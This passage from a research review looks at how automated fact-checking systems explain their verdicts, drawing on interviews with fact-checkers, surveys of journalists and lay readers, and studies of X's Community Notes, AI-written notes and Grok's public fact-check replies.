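In most of these experiments, researchers decided what an explanation should contain and then measured its effects. Other researchers have asked fact-checkers and readers what they want from explanations. Fact-checkers mostly ask for a record they can audit, while lay readers ask for something they can understand quickly. Giving either group what it asks for does not always help.

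### How fact-checkers reach and explain verdicts

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. Each spent about an hour describing a claim they had recently checked, how they decided on the verdict and which tools they used.

Finding evidence was the main part of the fact-checkers' work. They looked for primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, and avoided citing news reports, which already contain someone's interpretation. They compared sources with each other and asked officials or academics when published sources didn't settle the question. Automated systems instead tend to rely on news articles and Wikipedia, and to assess each document separately.

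The fact-checkers found it harder to say how they got from the evidence to a verdict, and several mentioned instinct. Their colleagues check these verdicts. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article appears.

All ten fact-checkers include links to their sources so that readers can repeat the check. Some avoid paid software because readers could not use it. But they leave some of their steps out of the published explanation, because research is messy and readers need a clear argument. Human explanations are therefore also simplified accounts of how someone reached a verdict.

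Fact-checkers adapt their explanations to the verdict. For a false claim, they explain why it is false and where it came from, then give the correct information. Half-true claims need longer explanations because readers have to learn what is missing. When the evidence is inconclusive, some fact-checkers drop the claim, while others publish what they found and let readers decide.

They also worried that readers may remember only the word "true" or "false", however good the explanation is. A Polish director said he would rather readers remembered a sentence, such as one saying that a claim contradicts the most recent reports. Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica already publish verdicts of a sentence or more. The director also saw a risk in using sentences, because they leave more room for loaded wording. But he thought that labels with no explanation would amount to censorship.

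### What fact-checkers want a system to show

The fact-checkers wanted an automated system to show which sources it had used and which passages led to the verdict, so they could check both. They also wanted it to explain its search in terms a journalist would use. For example, an American journalist suggested a tool could report that it had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by keyword. An actual tool had instead linked her to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not follow. Seven of the ten also asked about the system's origins, especially its training data. This mattered most to those working outside the West, where tools often failed on local languages and accents.

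Eight fact-checkers talked about uncertainty. Many tools express it as a percentage, but one asked what the difference was between 65% and 74%. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. He wanted reasons, such as a warning that a key report came from a scientist with many retracted papers. The researchers add that a system should identify missing information, so that a fact-checker knows what to ask an expert.

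They disagreed about how closely an explanation should match how the system worked. Three would accept clues that were easy to pass on to readers, even if they did not reflect how the system reached its verdict. The American journalist worried that a system's account of its own method might be made up. An invented account would defeat the purpose of an audit, because a fact-checker could confirm every source and still not know why the system had reached its verdict.

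### What 103 journalists thought of one system

Much of the interview and survey evidence concerns a system that Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025) built and described in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*. The system uses GPT-4o to turn a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five assuming the claim is true and five assuming it is false. For the claim that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying federal unemployment benefits related to COVID, it asked whether this was so and whether records showed another state starting later.

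For each question, the system retrieves ten web pages, excluding those of fact-checking organisations, then summarises them and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". A classifier predicts one of PolitiFact's six verdicts from the number of answers of each kind. A language model then writes a full article explaining the verdict, and another program shortens it. The process takes about 15 minutes per claim.

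The researchers recruited 103 journalists through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and 93% of them reported fact-checking experience. After reading a description of the process with one worked example, the journalists rated the questions, some of the answers and the final summary for five claims. They also compared each summary with one written by a human fact-checker. The reported ratings do not cover the full articles.

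| What they rated | Above "adequate" | "Adequate" | Below "adequate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions cover the claim | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| Summary covers the claim | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Summary supports the verdict | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Process is trustworthy | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Process is transparent | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Choice of sources is transparent | 38% | 45% | 17% |

Altoe and colleagues describe these as high marks, but they count "adequate", the middle of the scale, as favourable. By that standard, 83% approved of how openly the system chose its sources, but only 38% rated this above "adequate". In their comments, journalists also raised concerns about sources and bias and asked for clear criteria for choosing sources. These comments match what the ten fact-checkers said and are the most useful result of the survey.

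Journalists found the machine's summary more credible and rigorous than the human one in 60% of the evaluations, and less so in only 19%. Yet they considered the two summaries factually aligned in only 67%. If these figures come from the same evaluations, then in at least 14% of them a journalist saw a factual mismatch but still found the machine's summary at least as credible as the human one. Some mismatches may have been harmless, such as an extra fact in the machine's summary. But a journalist who had only the two summaries could not easily tell which was right.

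The survey therefore doesn't show that the summaries were accurate, although Altoe and colleagues present it partly as a check for invented facts. To check accuracy, the journalists would have had to compare the summaries with the web pages. The survey also didn't measure whether the journalists would notice a wrong verdict, which matters because the system makes many mistakes. Its best version was right on 80% of political claims, counting a verdict one step away from the human one as correct. Random guessing would score about 44% by this measure if all six verdicts were equally common. The final version scored 70% on a broader mix of claims, even after the researchers had removed unverifiable claims and claims about images.

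The participants' expertise is also hard to judge. Altoe and colleagues relied on Prolific's employment filter and described no further check. The call for volunteers for *Show Me the Work* attracted over 200 spurious responses and 31 genuine ones.

### What lay readers prefer

The studies of lay readers' preferences are small. *Explanation Preferences in XAI Fact-Checkers* (Lim and Perrault, 2022), a conference poster, reports preliminary results from 22 people. Participants preferred explanations that resembled human fact-checking, used text or contained more detail.

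Singh (2023) interviewed 20 students at Delft University of Technology for a bachelor's thesis there, *How do different explanation presentation strategies of feature and data attribution techniques*. The students rated explanations in six formats from 1 to 5. A passage of evidence with the important words highlighted received the highest average rating, 4.0, and 14 of the 20 students preferred it to seeing only the important words. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 48% to 85%. Technical students also may not be typical readers.

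The charts did much worse. One student compared a passage coloured by each word's influence to a Christmas tree. Word clouds, which show influential words in larger type, scored 3.5 for looks but 1.8 for being convincing. Singh concludes that people want simple, structured text with all the available context.

The 22 participants preferred more detail, and most of the students preferred the longer of the two text formats, so these two studies don't show that lay readers want explanations to be as short as possible. These readers seem to want to find the point easily, and highlighting or a clear first sentence could help them do that without removing the rest.

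Larger studies suggest that no single format suits everyone. In their 2023 experiment, Lim and Perrault collected 133 usable comments on the explanations, of which 69 were positive and 36 negative. One participant called a chart cluttered, while another found the same type of chart simple and easy to use. Twenty-three people distrusted the fact-checker, often because they suspected political bias, and a clearer layout would be unlikely to change that.

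Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, held a focus group with eight people and then tested three working prototypes in an experiment with 344. Users said they preferred simplified, visually intuitive features. But the explanations did not generally increase trust or make the system easier to use, compared with a system that gave none. They sometimes made people less certain and less likely to agree with the system's classification, which would be good if the classification was wrong.

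### How far to trust what people say they need

Interviews are good at uncovering problems that researchers had not thought of. Few computer scientists would have guessed, for example, that fact-checkers avoid paid tools for their readers' sake. Interviews are much worse at showing how common a need is. If one in five fact-checkers had a particular need, about one in nine random groups of ten would include nobody who had it.

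*Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022), based on interviews with Central European fact-checkers and a survey across Europe, treats each problem as a need for something that would solve it. That is a sensible starting point, but a feature designed to solve a problem may still fail. For example, the fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* wanted systems to explain their uncertainty. Warren and other researchers gave lay readers such explanations, but this made no significant difference to how much they relied on wrong predictions. This doesn't prove the fact-checkers wrong, because the experiment hid the sources' names and so could not test a warning about an unreliable scientist, which one of them had wanted.

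People may also want information that misleads them. An Indian fact-checker said that when he was only half sure something was AI-generated, a tool's confidence score made him more confident. This helps if the score is reliable, but he could not tell whether it was.

Ratings of usefulness have a similar weakness. In *Show me the evidence*, the group without explanations saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty score, yet rated it 4.7 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.1 for a real explanation of the verdict. A favourable rating may therefore depend little on the reasons given. When the system's verdict was wrong, readers still rated the real explanations 4.8.

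This makes it hard to interpret surveys without a comparison group. Users of a browser extension described in *Verify as You Go* (2026) gave an average rating of 4.10, apparently out of 5, to the statement that its explanations helped them understand why it had flagged a news item. The researchers suggest that the tool builds people's ability to judge independently, but the ratings cannot show this, and Rani and colleagues found no sign of it in a month-long experiment with a chatbot.

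Self-reports can also miss a benefit. Epstein and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,473 Americans in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021). Warnings with explanations may have worked better, even though people did not report trusting them more. The researchers call the evidence that they worked better only "directional", which is weaker than Schmitt and colleagues' summary suggested.

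### One explanation for both audiences

A short answer that readers can expand to see the evidence could serve both groups. One of Lim and Perrault's participants asked for "something small but eye catching" with a link to the explanation. Singh recommends hiding some of the context until the reader asks for it. One of the Polish fact-checkers already structures articles in a similar way, starting with a list of arguments for the verdict and rewriting the article if those arguments don't lead to it.

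For the claim about Milwaukee's bus fares, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Always visible | False. Regular passengers pay about an average fare. |
| After one click | The cash fare is $2.25, or $1.75 with a Smart Card. Nine cities on the list charge more than $2.25, and the highest fare is $4. [Link to the list] |
| Full record | Search terms, sources used and rejected, who compiled the list, how many cities it covers, and what remains unknown |

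The first two layers are for ordinary readers, and the third is for anyone who wants to audit the verdict. The third layer has to come from the system's actual search, because a language model that writes it afterwards may describe a search that never happened.

The main weakness is that many readers will never open the lower layers. In *Show me the evidence*, 64% of participants opened every document, but the documents were on the same screen and participants were paid to take part. In earlier experiments, far fewer people opened sources they had to reach through links. Those who trusted the system more also tended to use the evidence less, so the readers most likely to accept a wrong verdict may be the least likely to look. The correlation was weak (−0.29), and it could also mean that reading the evidence lowered people's trust.

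The visible layer therefore has to be accurate on its own. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, it should mention the exception for patients with lung disease, even though this makes the answer longer. Fact-checkers can find such an exception in the full record, but most readers will see only the first few words.

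## Explanations in use on social platforms

People on X, formerly Twitter, come across short explanations while scrolling, whereas participants in experiments read them because researchers ask them to. Volunteers in X's Community Notes system write a few sentences of context, with links to sources, about posts they consider misleading. X releases the notes, ratings and scoring code, so outsiders can study the system in detail. Community Notes began as a small pilot in January 2021, and Meta now has its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. People wrote all the early notes on X, but AI programs now write more than half of those that X shows to everyone.

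### How X decides which notes to show

Other contributors first rate a proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. If a simple majority were enough, the larger or more active side could put notes on its opponents' posts, and contributors tend to target posts they disagree with.

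X doesn't ask raters about their politics but infers their viewpoints from past ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula, which counts a rating as 0, 0.5 or 1:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A program searches for the values that best fit millions of ratings. Raters who usually disagree get viewpoints with opposite signs. When a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, the last term is positive, so the formula already predicts approval, and that approval adds little to the note's helpfulness. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

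In an invented example, two notes each have 20 ratings. Each rater has a viewpoint of −1 (side A) or +1 (side B) and would rate a typical note 0.2.

| | Side A: "helpful" | Side B: "helpful" | Total approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Second note | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.60 |

The first note's ratings are 0.8 above the usual level on side A and 0.2 below it on side B. The formula treats the midpoint, 0.30, as the note's helpfulness and attributes the rest to viewpoint. The note therefore fails, although it is as popular as the second one, and it would still fail with another thousand supporters from side A.

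The formula also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, roughly as if each had nine extra ratings that showed no helpfulness. The second note's score becomes 0.60 × 20/29 = 0.41, just high enough for publication. With ten ratings in the same proportions, the score would be 0.32, too low to publish the note yet. The real system has further conditions, and since late 2025 a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

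This rule tests for agreement rather than truth, though the two often go together. Miller and other Community Notes staff cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But an accurate note can fail the test because one side dislikes it. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that, among posts users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check, political posts attracted notes more often than technology posts (20% against 15%). Of the posts with notes, however, X displayed a note on only about 13% of the political ones, compared with a third of the technology ones.

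X also never displays notes that confirm a post, although they make up about a fifth of all the notes contributors write. Readers therefore see only corrections and may assume that unmarked posts are true, as in Hsu and colleagues' experiment with stop signs.

### AI programs as note writers

X began allowing outside AI programs to write Community Notes in July 2025, according to Laprevotte, and X's staff say they admitted the first program on 2 September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) is the main account of what followed. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating their own product.

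A new program must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, including that at least 95% of the links work. X then sets its daily limit by taking the number of its notes that raters found helpful, subtracting the number they found unhelpful, and dividing by the total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This discourages spam, but it also gives developers a reason to have their programs avoid false posts on which raters are likely to disagree.

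The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. It takes posts that users have asked to have checked, predicts which could get a successful note, and has two versions of Grok search for evidence and write drafts. Other models reject weak drafts, including those whose sources don't match the images in the post. If a note's first few ratings are poor, the program deletes the note to save raters' time.

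In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed publicly, while using 22% of all ratings. In early February, a tracker run by the publication Indicator had put the share of helpful notes written by AI at about 23%.

Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes rated helpful and shown grew by 86.0% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. They partly credit AI writers, which is plausible given how many of the notes AI now writes. But the figure compares two dates, and X also started using the more permissive second model between them.

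They also describe AI notes as additional to human ones, because 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal. Their figures suggest this is only partly right. If the Community Writer still had its 52% share in September, when the total was 1.86 times its old level, everyone else wrote the other 48%, which is about 89% of the old total. Human output therefore seems to have fallen by at least a tenth. Some volunteers may have skipped posts that already had an AI note.

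The Community Writer's success consists of good ratings for its notes. One of its Grok models learned from notes that people had found helpful, which carries the same risk to fidelity as training on simulated readers' preferences. Contributors can at least open the sources, and each note needs approval from contributors who disagree with each other.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own note-writing program on X. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, the program was slower than human writers, but its notes were better than the human average after allowing for how many raters saw them. Li and Bakker are more independent than the platform's staff, though they thank three staff members for discussions and have published with them before.

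### Human suggestions for Grok's drafts

On 5 February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, which contributors improve together. Grok writes the first draft, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to produce a new version.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of AI-generated notes from the first three months, covering 10,600 posts. They sorted the human suggestions by purpose and checked which ones Grok had adopted. Grok adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of wording edits, but only 4% of objections to using AI at all and 1% of value judgements. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable. The researchers are at the University of Washington,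 but two of them have also written papers with Community Notes staff.

Later versions of the notes scored higher for helpfulness than first drafts, and De and colleagues conclude that human feedback improves the notes. It probably does, but the scores may overstate the improvement. Grok is more likely to replace a note that raters dislike, and an unusually low score tends to rise at the next rating even if the note is no better. The raters also change, since only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

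Despite the revisions, 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. A shortage of ratings explains much of this. The median collaborative note had five raters, against 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Under the main formula, a note with five ratings would need to average 1.1 points above what its raters usually give, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would almost certainly fail even if all five gave it the top rating. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the texts are bad. About three quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so they may also have been harder to check or less widely seen.

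### What notes do to sharing

People share a post much less once a note appears on it. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts whose proposed notes X did not display. They tracked how reposting changed in each group around the time the note appeared and found that notes reduced reposts by 61% over the next 12 hours. The reduction was smaller for posts about politics or health and for posts from accounts with many followers. People were also more likely to delete their post if it had a note. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared noted posts with weighted combinations of posts without notes and found a 46% drop in reposts.

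These percentages apply only to reposts made after a note appears. In Chuai and colleagues' data, from October 2022 to June 2024, the median note took 18 hours to appear, while the average post received half of its reposts from the first 36 hours within about six hours. Notes therefore prevented only 15% of reposts over those 36 hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate the figure would have been 52% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

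Most false posts never get a visible note, so the effect on misinformation as a whole must be smaller still. Of the posts that Grok judged false in Wack and Warren's sample, 7% had one. If notes prevented 15% of reposts of those posts and no reposts of the others, they would reduce total reposts of false posts by about 1%. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different years and relies on Grok's verdicts. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, find it curious that the same researchers reported a large drop in the spread of noted posts and, in another study, no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results can be correct, because a large effect on a few posts, late in their spread, is hard to detect in the total.

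Notes don't seem to make authors more careful either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. On average, a first correction changed the number of posts by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading content posted 10% more after a correction. There is weaker evidence that these accounts also produced more misleading posts.

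None of these studies can show which part of a note reduces sharing, because the noted posts received an explanation, a source and a visible sign of dispute together, and the comparison posts received none of them. Chuai and colleagues found larger reductions for notes with higher helpfulness scores, which may mean the wording matters. But raters may also agree most easily about the most obvious falsehoods, which people would stop sharing after any warning. X could settle this by randomly showing some readers the full note and others a bare warning.

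A drop in reposts doesn't show that readers judged the claim better. Some may have believed the note, while others still believed the post but didn't want to be seen sharing it. Reposts would also drop if X showed noted posts to fewer people. There is experimental evidence that such notes can change beliefs. In *Trust the crowd*, crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in false claims about homelessness as effectively as expert ones. Some of X's readers therefore probably learn from the notes, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

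### Publishing more notes, sooner

X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, and Meta about 6%. Historically, notes on X appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had happened. AI can write a draft within minutes, but people still have to rate it before it can appear.

Many unpublished notes seem to need only more ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main formula's other conditions but fell short on helpfulness. About a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from established contributors after the first day.

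In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed publishing notes by precedent, meaning that X would compare a note's ratings with those of notes it has already published. It would compare support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, including those with strong views. To qualify, a note must do at least as well on every measure as five published notes did when X approved them. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and it is ruled out if any rejected note did at least as well on every measure. Finally, it must still qualify after one more strongly negative rating.

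Laprevotte tested this on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026.

| | X's system | Precedent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notes published | 91,670 | 105,019 |
| Notes published by this system only | 22,596 | 35,945 |
| Share of "helpful" ratings for those notes | 86.5% | 85.8% |

The ratings in the last row come from people X had shown notes at random, so they had not sought out the posts. These people liked the two sets of notes about equally. If X used both systems together, it would publish 39% more notes than it does now.

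The gain in speed is smaller. When both systems published a note, the precedent rule published it a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The average gain was 9.3 hours because the rule avoided some very long waits. Under the rule, one established account could block 6% of the notes it targeted instead of 24%, but five colluding accounts could get 18% of their chosen notes published instead of 4%. That may be a bad trade-off for fact-checks, because misleading readers with a false note that the platform appears to approve is worse than leaving them without a note. These results also come from replaying old ratings, so they don't show how contributors would respond to seeing more notes published.

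### Asking a chatbot in public

X users can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers in public. Indicator reports that this was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on X. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts in their main sample ever had a visible Community Note, and the median note appeared more than seven hours after the first request.

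Grok also confirms true posts, which Community Notes cannot do publicly. Among posts that it called either true or false, it judged 51% true. If those judgments are roughly right, about half the posts people question are true, and a system that displays only corrections can't help with those.

A Grok answer is often harder to check than a note. Only 30% of the answers linked to or named a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% gave no support. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that the answers also often reach few people, since they appear among the replies.

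*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's public answers with professional fact-checkers' judgements of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity, which also answered requests on X, agreed 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. A later version of the research, which Wack and Warren summarise, found a smaller gap. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings for 188 posts, and fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%.

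Professionals disagree so often about these posts that no system could score much higher on this measure, and two systems with the same score could make quite different mistakes. Comparing the chatbots with each other reveals more about serious errors. On 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, one chatbot's verdict was true and the other's was false. At least one verdict must have been wrong each time, so their average rate of outright error was at least 6.8%. That rate may be higher during breaking news, when there is little reliable evidence to find. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties while fake footage of air strikes was spreading on X.

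In a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues measured whether people believed Grok's answers, which Wack and Warren did not. Seeing a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that the answer came from Grok, whose name appears on every answer it posts on X. This difference did not occur with Perplexity.
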